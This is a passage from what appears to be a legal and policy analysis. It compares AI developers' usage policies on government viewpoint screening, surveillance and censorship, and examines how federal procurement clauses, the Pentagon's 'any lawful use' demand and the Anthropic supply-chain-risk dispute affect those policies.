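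Google's and Microsoft's rules also depend on consent. Google bans anything that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", and Microsoft bans ongoing surveillance of a person without valid consent. AWS bans only "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification". The difference could matter to a visa applicant abroad, who may have no First Amendment rights. If an American agency can lawfully search her posts without her consent, it can probably use AWS to do so without breaking this rule.

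Anthropic is the only one of the five with a rule specifically against screening for a government. It bans finding content to censor for a government organisation, even where local law permits the censorship. Microsoft singles out one kind of government customer in another field, by forbidding facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". OpenAI requires customers to obtain its "review and approval" before they use its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. An immigration agency that makes arrests would presumably need that approval, but an official who repeated Fox's screen today at a federal agency that funds museums and scholars would not.

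Anthropic and Microsoft both forbid customers to infer a person's political opinions from biometric data, such as face scans. Their lists of protected characteristics are almost identical, and Microsoft says it rephrased its code partly to fit new laws such as the EU AI Act. But officials screening for political views would normally read what a person has written, and neither company specifically bans inferring political opinions from text. Microsoft more generally bans inferring "sensitive information about people without their explicit consent", with an exception for governments.

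OpenAI's rule on inference is the broadest. It forbids the "classification of individuals based on their social behavior, personal traits" or biometric data, and gives social scoring, profiling and "inferring sensitive attributes" as examples. It does not list which attributes are sensitive, though political opinion would normally count as one. The rule protects individuals, so it may not cover a question about a project or an anonymous post.

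Anthropic's narrower rule on scoring bars customers from rating individuals on their "trustworthiness or social behavior without notification or their consent". Because notification is enough, an agency could arguably comply by announcing that it scores people, as the State Department did when it declared all visa holders subject to continuous vetting. The separate ban on tracking has no exception for notification.

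All five companies require some human involvement in important decisions. Google bans automated decisions made "without human supervision" in high-risk fields, such as employment and social welfare, if they seriously damage individual rights. OpenAI bans the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Microsoft requires "appropriate human oversight" where a decision could affect someone's finances, opportunities or human rights. Amazon tells customers to assess the risks, test the system and provide oversight. An official who looks at the model's answers before acting on them can satisfy rules like these and still screen by viewpoint.

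Anthropic has the most exact version of this requirement. The reviewer must have training or experience in the field, have the authority to change the model's recommendation and "meaningfully review" it. Anyone subject to the decision must be "clearly told" that AI helped produce it, although the customer need not name the model. That disclosure could help people challenge a screening decision. Microsoft also requires customers to disclose AI-generated decisions, so that nobody mistakes them for a person's.

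Anthropic's requirements apply only in eleven listed areas, which include immigration status and public benefits but not research grants. A scholar might argue that her fellowship counts as government "assistance", but a museum would find that harder to argue because the requirements protect individuals. Anthropic also excludes internal analysis that is not itself the final recommendation, and it does not require review when a model recommends granting or continuing a public benefit. An agency could therefore let Claude clear people automatically and send only the others to an official, who would know that the model had picked them out.

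The rules on political activity have little effect on screening. OpenAI forbids political campaigning, but its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale, which an official who sorts other people's messages does not do. Anthropic forbids conduct designed to "discourage legitimate political participation through deception or intimidation". Read literally, this could cover a government that uses AI to frighten foreign students out of protesting, which is close to what the unions allege about Catch and Revoke. However, Anthropic put the rule in a section about elections, next to voter suppression, and may not have meant it to apply so broadly.

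### Applying the rules to three screens

The table applies the policies' published wording to three uses of a model for screening: officials ask whether each grant relates to a theme they dislike, an agency scores visa holders' posts for hostility, and a ministry chooses posts for removal. The verdicts are interpretations of that wording, and a company could interpret its own rules differently. They also don't account for any exception that a company grants to a particular customer.

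| Company | Version | Grants sorted by theme | Visa holders' posts scored | Posts chosen for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Microsoft | 1 April 2025 | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Amazon | 13 January 2025 | Allowed, with oversight and testing | Unclear | Allowed |
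| Google | 17 December 2024 | Allowed, with human supervision | Forbidden | Allowed |

The table leaves out general bans on illegal or harmful use, because they rarely make clear beforehand whether a particular use is allowed. Every company tells customers to obey the law, but a developer that relied on this rule to stop Fox would have had to predict McMahon's decision more than a year in advance. A ban on illegal use is even weaker in a country where the law requires censorship, because a ministry that censors is obeying the law.

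The grant screen is the hardest to match to a rule, because most of the rules protect people and the official is asking about projects. One Anthropic rule might apply. It forbids "discriminatory practices" based on protected attributes, which include race, religion and gender but not political opinion. McMahon found that DOGE had sorted projects by several of these attributes, so repeating its screen with Claude would probably break the rule. If the official screened for "climate change" instead of "DEI", he would still be punishing an opinion, but the rule would no longer apply.

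OpenAI forbids customers to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights", and free expression is a human right. The agency could answer, as Justice Scalia did in *Finley*, that declining to fund speech does not restrict it. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions does not settle the matter either, because Fox could claim to have reviewed the answers and OpenAI does not define what counts as a review. The rule's current wording is also newer than Fox's screen. When he put his question to ChatGPT, the January 2025 version of OpenAI's policies was in force.

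Microsoft forbids "classifying, or filtering content in ways that can inflict harm" on individuals, organisations or society. Of the five rules, only this one both describes the technique and protects organisations, such as the museums that lost money. But almost any use of AI to reject applications harms someone, and Microsoft presumably does not mean to ban all such uses.

AWS's policy would require an official to evaluate the risks and put suitable testing and oversight in place if the grant decisions counted as "consequential". Fox's screen probably wouldn't have met this requirement, but an agency that did this work could go ahead with a similar screen.

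The companies' policies protect people, including visa holders, much better than projects. OpenAI's ban on classifying individuals directly covers scoring a visa holder for hostility. Anthropic's ban on tracking covers it too, and if the score led to an arrest, the agency would also break Anthropic's rule against using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" about whom to investigate, arrest or detain, even if a person reviewed the decision.

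Anthropic lets officials use Claude to recommend an immigration status if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant knows about the AI. An officer could therefore ask Claude to assess an application form but could not have it watch the applicant's social media accounts without her consent. The consent requirement is harder to apply to student visa applicants, who have to make their accounts public. The State Department could argue that anyone who unlocks an account to get a visa has agreed to a check. That argument is weaker for someone who already holds a visa and is now subject to continuous vetting.

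Under Microsoft's code, continuous vetting would probably break both the ban on ongoing surveillance and a ban on "predictive profiling" that leads to unfavourable treatment. A single check on one applicant could instead fall under Microsoft's exception for governments. Google's rule on monitoring is simple, but it is part of a list of limits on "generating or distributing content", a phrase that doesn't easily describe recording a number in a government file. Whether Amazon's policy forbids the monitoring depends on whether the monitoring is lawful, which is the undecided question in the unions' lawsuit.

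**Removing posts.** Only Anthropic's policy clearly forbids the ministry's use. It would also forbid the screen behind the leaked Chinese dataset if the builders were working for the state. The policy allows content moderation, so a platform can use Claude to apply its own rules. It is harder to apply when a platform writes those rules to match a government's demands, because the same work could be described as moderation or as censorship on the government's behalf.

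OpenAI could rely on its human rights rule against viewpoint screening. Its ban on accounts linked to Chinese security services is not a clear precedent, because their tool monitored posts but did not remove them. Microsoft's rule on harmful filtering describes a censor's work quite well, since it mentions harm to "society", but Microsoft does not explain who decides what harms society, and a ministry would presumably claim to be preventing harm. Google and Amazon have no specific rule against a ministry asking a model which posts are politically sensitive, as long as it does not track the people who wrote them.

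### Exceptions for government customers

A government whose use would break these rules can often ask for different ones. Anthropic may sign tailored contracts with governments on one condition, that it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to limit the harms the policy addresses. This clause covers the whole policy, so it doesn't stop Anthropic from relaxing the ban on censorship. Agencies without such a contract must follow the ordinary rules. For instance, Anthropic's terms for federal buyers who go through the reseller Carahsoft require them to comply with the Usage Policy.

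OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions" to some partners. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and each exception covers only the approved use. OpenAI does not say which restrictions it is willing to lift. Its policy lists classifying individuals among the things users may "never" do, but does not exclude that ban from the exceptions.

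Even OpenAI's approved national security and police customers may not use its tools for "mass domestic surveillance" or to evade legal obligations or oversight, and they must preserve human judgment in high-stakes decisions. OpenAI applies the same principles to its existing work with the Pentagon. In an earlier statement about the Pentagon contract, OpenAI gave a "social credit" system as an example of the high-stakes automated decisions it would not support.

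These limits protect fewer people than OpenAI's ordinary rules do. A hostility score for each visa applicant abroad is not obviously domestic surveillance, and a list of 5,000 protesters may not be "mass". The limits may also not cover lawful surveillance. In a June 2026 statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance, along with war crimes and torture, among the illegal activities it prohibits. If the ban covers only illegal surveillance, it adds little to the law.

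Microsoft writes its exception into its code of conduct, so an agency does not have to apply for it. A government body may infer sensitive information about people without their consent if it acts "in a lawful manner" under judicial oversight, in a country with "a fair and independent judiciary". An American agency would expect to qualify, while a ministry in a one-party state should not. Because the use must be lawful, an agency also loses the exception if its screening violates the First Amendment. But a court would usually have to decide whether it does, and Microsoft does not explain who decides in the meantime, or who judges whether a country's courts are independent.

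Google may make exceptions for any customer where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". Its policy does not mention governments or set out a procedure for these exceptions. A government agency could argue more easily than most customers that its work benefits the public.

Amazon's policy has no exceptions, but it also has fewer bans. Under an unusual term, customers agree to give AWS information about their "intended uses" on request, so Amazon could ask an agency what it planned to do with a set of labels. The answer might help Amazon tell a political scientist from a censor when both send the same prompt.

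### How the wording has changed since 2024

The companies have rewritten their rules several times since 2024, and they nearly always describe the changes as clarifications. The changes that matter to governments have both loosened and tightened the rules.

Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced a revision that simplified the language and, according to the company, introduced no new policies. An earlier text of the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* restricted content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts", words that someone who lost a grant or a visa to a biased screen could have cited. The current version omits those words but still bans tracking without consent in almost the same terms.

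Microsoft's earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* also had no exception for governments. It forbade customers to infer sensitive attributes such as race or religion. In 2025 Microsoft merged its codes for generative AI, face recognition and speech into one, which it said would fit emerging regulation better. The merged code contains the exception, which may have come from one of the other codes but now applies to language models as well. Microsoft extended it to every model on Foundry in 2026. According to SAMexpert, Microsoft said it wanted common terms for all Azure services that use AI.

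OpenAI has widened its rule on human review. Its *Usage policies* (2025) applied the rule to "high-stakes decisions" in a fixed list of areas, such as housing, employment and migration. The 2026 version applies it to "actions", including submissions and transactions, that materially affect a person's rights or "other consequential interests", and presents the areas as examples. A scholar who lost a fellowship could now argue that the rule protects her, even though research funding is not on the list.

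The same update added OpenAI's existing national security principles to the policy and set out the approval requirement for police and national security work. OpenAI's changelog gives little reason for the changes beyond a wish to clarify, but in the principles, OpenAI attributes its new approach to "changes in AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment".

Anthropic's biggest changes have been to its surveillance rules. The clause on tailored contracts for governments was already in the version that took effect in June 2024. A later version, which Gizmodo quoted in its report on the FBI's frustration, banned tracking a person's physical location, emotional state or communication without consent. The 2026 text adds online activities and associations, and it covers stored data as well as live monitoring. The criminal justice rule is also broader. It used to bar customers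 from making "determinations on criminal justice applications", and it now bars them from using Claude even to suggest whom the police should investigate. The wording of the ban on finding content to censor for a government has not changed.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the changes clarify existing rules, and that the company drew on patterns of misuse it had seen over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Anthropic had found state media outlets and government propaganda offices using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, points out that even a clarification has practical effects, because a customer or legal department can now cite the explicit wording against a company that builds on Claude.

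Anthropic loosened its rules in one respect by dropping its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, as *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) also reported. Campaigns can now use Claude to tailor messages to particular voters, as long as they don't deceive or intimidate anyone. Tailoring often begins with a guess about what each voter believes, which is also the first step in viewpoint screening. A campaign wants that guess to persuade people, but a ruling party that also controls an agency's files could use it for other purposes. Anthropic's ban on tracking would still apply if the guess came from monitoring someone's accounts without consent.

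Anthropic and OpenAI both published their latest usage policies in October 2026, five months after McMahon's ruling. Neither added a rule about sorting grants or any other writing by the opinions expressed.

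## Does a usage policy bind a government customer?

A usage policy binds a federal agency only if it becomes part of the agency's contract and no higher-ranking term overrides it. Private customers usually accept a developer's terms by clicking "I agree", but a federal official who does the same generally cannot commit the government, because only contracting officers have written authority to sign for an agency. If Justin Fox used an ordinary ChatGPT account, OpenAI could have closed it for breaking its rules, but would have struggled to enforce those rules against the National Endowment for the Humanities.

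### How a vendor's terms enter a federal contract

Federal acquisition rules direct agencies to buy commercial software under the licence that the vendor offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the agency's needs. Defence rules take the same approach. A usage policy attached to a developer's ordinary terms can therefore become part of a federal contract without negotiation.

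A usage policy that becomes part of a government contract ranks low among the contract's terms. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, describes the ranking on General Services Administration (GSA) contracts. The Coalition is an association of companies that sell to the government. The schedule of supplies and services comes first, and the vendor's own agreement comes below it. If two terms conflict, the higher one applies.

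Some vendor terms do not bind a federal buyer. An agency can't promise to cover a vendor's unlimited future losses, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated. GSA's standard terms also cancel clauses that force disputes into private arbitration or renew a contract automatically. None of these rules affects a ban on a particular use, so an agency that signs an ordinary contract containing Anthropic's policy has promised not to use Claude to find content for a government to censor.

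GSA's standard terms also prevent a vendor from materially changing a contract on its own. If a developer added a ban on viewpoint screening during a contract, the agency could argue that it never agreed to the ban. Agencies that signed before November 2026 could make the same argument about Anthropic's broader wording on surveillance.

### Agencies that buy through another company

An agency that gets a model through a reseller, a cloud platform or an integrator often has a contract with that company but not with the developer. A ban in the developer's usage policy then binds the agency only if that company passes it on, as Anthropic's terms for buyers who go through Carahsoft do. If an integrator leaves the ban out, the developer can enforce it only against the integrator. Cutting off the integrator could also cut off every other agency that uses its product.

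GSA has tried the reverse, imposing the government's conditions on developers. A draft contract clause that it published in June 2026 required companies selling AI to pass the government's terms on to whoever had built the model. BSA, the software industry's trade association, objected in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) that these would really be "flow ups", because contractors generally have no leverage over developers. An integrator with a product built on Claude would be bound by one set of terms with the government and another with Anthropic, and might be unable to change either. BSA also quotes three senators who complained that the clause would make contractors liable for AI suppliers that had no direct relationship with any federal agency.

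The question is simpler when a contractor uses a model for its own work. In the final version of the clause, GSA generally exempted AI tools that contractors use internally and do not deliver to the government. If an agency hired a consultancy to review grants and the consultancy used a commercial chatbot to do it, the consultancy would be an ordinary customer of the developer, and the usage policy would apply to it in full.

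### "Any lawful use" at the Pentagon

The Pentagon decided to use its contracts to remove developers' restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. It also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Agencies could already ask a developer for an exception to its policy, but the memorandum made this a standard demand in the Pentagon's contracts.

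Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, and the dispute went to court. Other developers accepted the lawful-use standard, though the wording they accepted on domestic surveillance varied.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, reportedly agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use them on classified systems for all lawful purposes. No exception for surveillance in its contract is publicly known.

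OpenAI published parts of its own agreement, which also permits all lawful purposes. After criticism, it announced a new provision that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban includes deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought from commercial brokers, a practice existing law often allows. OpenAI also said the contract refers to surveillance law as it stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not widen what the Pentagon may do.

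Google's terms are known only from press reports. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". A surveillance programme with a human supervisor might satisfy that wording.

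OpenAI's wording is the strongest of the three, but it would not protect most of the people whom the US government has screened for their opinions since 2025. It refers to "U.S. persons," which in surveillance law broadly means citizens and permanent residents. Foreign students on visas are neither, so an analyst could sort their posts by their views on Gaza without breaking this term. Like most of the published policies, it also protects people better than projects, so an official would probably not break it by asking a model which of the Pentagon's university research grants related to DEI.

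### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause published on 6 March, proposed a similar rule for the contracts GSA manages. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The ban covered the policies of any company that operated or licensed the system, including a developer whose model was built into an integrator's product.

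The draft also overrode any conflicting vendor policy or commercial agreement. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that this included terms of sale the government had already accepted. With these provisions in force, an official could have put Fox's question to any model on a covered contract. The developer could not have cited its usage policy as a reason to refuse, and only the law would have limited the request.

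GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If a developer had trained its model not to score visa holders for hostility, the draft would have forbidden the refusal but not required the developer to retrain the model. This exemption would not have covered a filter placed in front of the model. The lawyers Ramsden and Loring note in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (2026) that a contractor may be unable to make a model produce what the agency asked for.

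The March draft let both sides revise the licence terms for a particular order, so an agency could have chosen to keep a developer's restrictions. But a developer would have needed the agency's consent to keep them.

Suppliers objected at once. The Professional Services Council warned in its comments that the draft could limit agencies' access to commercial AI (PSC 2026). GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of the next two updates to its main catalogue of approved suppliers. On 17 June it published a revised draft that would let the government use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract.

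Lawyers disagreed about whether GSA had kept the ban on refusals in its June draft. Ramsden and Loring treated it as still there, as did Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. However, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, reported that both the ban and the any-lawful-purpose licence were gone. The law firm Wiley also reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA had removed the ban. GSA probably had removed it, because it had rewritten the licence paragraph that contained the ban, and BSA objected to the word "irrevocable" in the new paragraph but did not complain about refusals.

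GSA issued the final text at the end of September after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes its main terms and mentions no ban on refusals. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before formally changing them. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled it for the supplier catalogue on 6 November and has not set a date for the formal rulemaking.

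| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting vendor terms | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden |
| Duty to keep the model free of ideology | "Commercial efforts" | Must "ensure" it | Mostly replaced by "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy |
| Government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
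| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the model | No cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Up to 25 per cent of the affected order |

The final clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But a usage policy's ban on viewpoint screening does not conflict with a clause that mainly protects government data. The ban should remain in force unless another part of the contract permits all lawful uses.

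The data rules could still make the ban hard to enforce. The March draft limited human review of an agency's prompts to what was strictly necessary to run the system or respond to incidents. It also barred suppliers from using the government's data to inform their "business decisions", which an agency could have stretched to cover suspending its account. In August the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked whether the June draft still allowed people to review prompts to moderate abuse. The final clause gives companies that provide security, support and maintenance access to government data only as needed to perform the contract. A developer that wanted to check an agency's prompts for viewpoint screening would have to show that doing so was necessary to perform the contract.

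GSA also added a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or could be used to infer its nonpublic activities. A developer that learned from its logs that an agency was screening grants by viewpoint might therefore be barred from warning the grantees.

### The government's conditions on the models

While the administration was trying to remove developers' limits on its use of their models, it was also restricting what the models could express. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that barred agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The order's two "unbiased AI principles" require a model to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In December the Office of Management and Budget, the White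 House budget office, issued guidance that required suppliers to document how their models work and told agencies to revise their procurement policies. The documents that agencies should request include the vendor's acceptable-use policy, so the budget office evidently expected suppliers to have one.

GSA wrote the order into its March draft, which required a neutral model that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June draft dropped the example, made the duty stricter, and listed places where bias might enter, such as training data and system prompts (standing instructions to the model). The final clause instead calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

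Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, reacted with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the original requirement unworkable, but acknowledged that GSA could not ignore the president's order. Corynne McSherry, the legal director of EFF, did not object to testing models for bias, but worried that "ideological content" could become code for anything officials disliked and a reason to refuse to work with a company.

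Officials might call a ban on viewpoint screening partisan. A developer that told an agency not to search for DEI grants, for example, would be refusing to help with something the president had ordered. The final clause makes it easier to act on that accusation because it lets the government suspend a model at any time without first proving fault. A developer punished for its public position might have a First Amendment claim, but the government has much more freedom when it simply chooses a different product.

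The final clause requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty" when reliable information is incomplete, which could work against a careless screen. A model that followed this term would probably have responded to Fox's undefined question in many cases by stating that it could not answer properly.

### What "lawful" leaves open

An all-lawful-uses clause doesn't permit an illegal screen. But the contract may not settle who decides whether a screen is legal, and in practice the agency's lawyers decide first. The government defended the humanities cancellations until McMahon ruled against it in May 2026, 13 months after the letters went out. If OpenAI had objected in April 2025 under such a contract, the agency could have answered that no court had found anything unlawful.

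Even a court ruling may not settle the question for the next agency. Neither McMahon's decision nor the Ninth Circuit's binds courts nationwide, so an administration can say both are wrong and continue elsewhere until the Supreme Court decides. The case over AI searches of social media has only passed its first stage, so the government can still argue that the searches are legal.

It is also unclear which act has to be lawful. The First Amendment restricts acting on a label far more than labelling, so an agency could say that it used the model only to label and that a person decided on the cancellation separately. A developer could reply that the labelling and the cancellation were one operation, as they were in Fox's spreadsheet, but only if it knew about the cancellation.

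The gap between what the law permits and what a usage policy permits is wider for foreign targets. Scoring the posts of visa applicants abroad may be entirely lawful, even though Anthropic's published policy forbids it. A contract clause that permits all lawful uses therefore removes the developer's protection in cases where the law offers none.

A developer could negotiate narrower wording, such as a promise that the agency will not use the model to identify people or projects by their opinions, even if the law allows it. It could also define "lawful" by the law in force at signing, as OpenAI says it did. The promise would restrict the agency more, because that law already does not prohibit most viewpoint labelling.

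### What a developer can do about a breach

If an agency has accepted a ban on viewpoint screening and the developer discovers that it is screening anyway, the developer could stop the service, make a legal claim or decline to renew the contract.

A company can usually suspend a private customer that breaks its rules, but federal commercial contracts generally require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. GSA's standard terms also stop a software supplier from cutting off the government on its own unless the contract allows it. An "irrevocable" licence would make suspension harder still, as BSA warned when it asked GSA to delete the word. If a developer suspended an agency and a judge later found that it had no right to, the government could terminate the contract for default, which can hurt a company's chances of winning other government work.

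These rules assume that the developer contracts directly with the government. A developer that sells through an integrator can suspend the integrator under the agreement between them, whatever the agency has signed. The suspension might put the integrator in breach of its promises to the government, so the integrator has a strong reason to demand in advance that the developer give up the right to suspend.

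If an agency breaks the usage policy, the company that holds the contract can file a claim with the contracting officer and, if that fails, go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Neither will normally order an agency to stop using a product in a certain way. The likely remedy is money, and a developer would struggle to prove a loss because the agency paid for every prompt. The grantees and visa holders harmed by the screening are not parties to the contract. A claim might still bring internal records to light, but the company could have to pay lawyers for years to sue its own customer.

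Declining to renew the contract is the legally safest option, because nothing ordinarily obliges a developer to sign another. It is also the slowest, because the screen keeps running until the current term ends, which gives the agency time to find another supplier. The developer loses the revenue and may also face punishment that reaches well beyond that contract. When Anthropic insisted on limits, the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

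Some developers have still acted against a government customer. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but only after the *Guardian* reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had reviewed its own business records and not the customer's data. It kept its other contracts with the ministry, so the cost was limited.

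### State and foreign contracts

The Israeli case shows that an ordinary usage policy can remain in force in a foreign government contract. Anthropic's ban on censorship should also apply to any foreign ministry that buys Claude on standard terms. A tailored contract might have different terms, and governments seldom publish these agreements. No published state or foreign contract appears to ban viewpoint screening by name.

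California has moved in the opposite direction from the Pentagon. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state officials to recommend new certifications for AI suppliers, in which a company would describe its safeguards against harms such as violations of free speech and unlawful surveillance. Because such a certificate would be a supplier's promise to the state, it would not stop a state agency from using the model to sort people by their opinions.

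## What happened when Anthropic refused to drop its limits?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The administration then told every federal agency to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label officials usually give to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had punished the company for its speech. Neither limit concerned viewpoint screening, but the dispute is the best evidence of what a developer risks by refusing a use the government wants.

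### The demand and the deadline

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the cases in San Francisco, set out the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government disputed few of these events.

Before the dispute, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own models, called Claude Gov, and a looser usage policy than other customers. The policy let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

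In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In January, a memorandum from Hegseth made the demand department-wide policy.

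Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could be so grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows practices that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. His argument about gaps in the law would also support a ban on viewpoint screening, because the First Amendment puts almost no limit on labelling people's opinions until an official acts on the labels. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

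Both sides also made their case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

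Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. Hegseth threatened to use it in a more unusual way, to make a company supply its product on terms it had rejected. He never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the Act allows that. If it does, an administration could override a developer's usage policy wherever it could claim a defence need. The two threats also contradicted each other, as Lin later observed, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

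### The orders of 27 February and the designation

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

President Trump responded on Truth Social the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban covered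 even commercial activity unrelated to military work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

The paperwork came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

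Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic had said that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A developer that bans viewpoint screening but offers case-by-case exceptions, as OpenAI does for some of its rules, could face the same accusation. Michael also complained in the memo that Anthropic had used the negotiations for its own public relations and acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

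Agencies with no part in warfare complied quickly. The housing finance regulator and the government's personnel office cut off Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

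Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that are challenged in different courts. One is a 2010 law that covers only the Pentagon's national security systems, and companies can challenge its use in an ordinary trial court. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under it.

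Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

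### What a company must prove

A government may not punish someone for expressing an opinion it may not ban, but the rules are looser when it is the speaker's employer or customer. These looser rules start with *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). A school board had fired a teacher for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher and told judges to weigh an employee's speech on public matters against the government's interest in running its services well.

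The Court extended this balancing to independent contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that contractors can sue if the government ends their contracts because of their speech, though the government can still win if its interests as a customer outweigh the speech.

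*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* concerned a New York regulator who allegedly attacked a critic's business by pressing insurers to drop the gun group. Lin noted that the Supreme Court refused to treat the case as being about "nonexpressive activity" merely because the regulator had targeted business relationships.

A company that claims retaliation has to prove three things:

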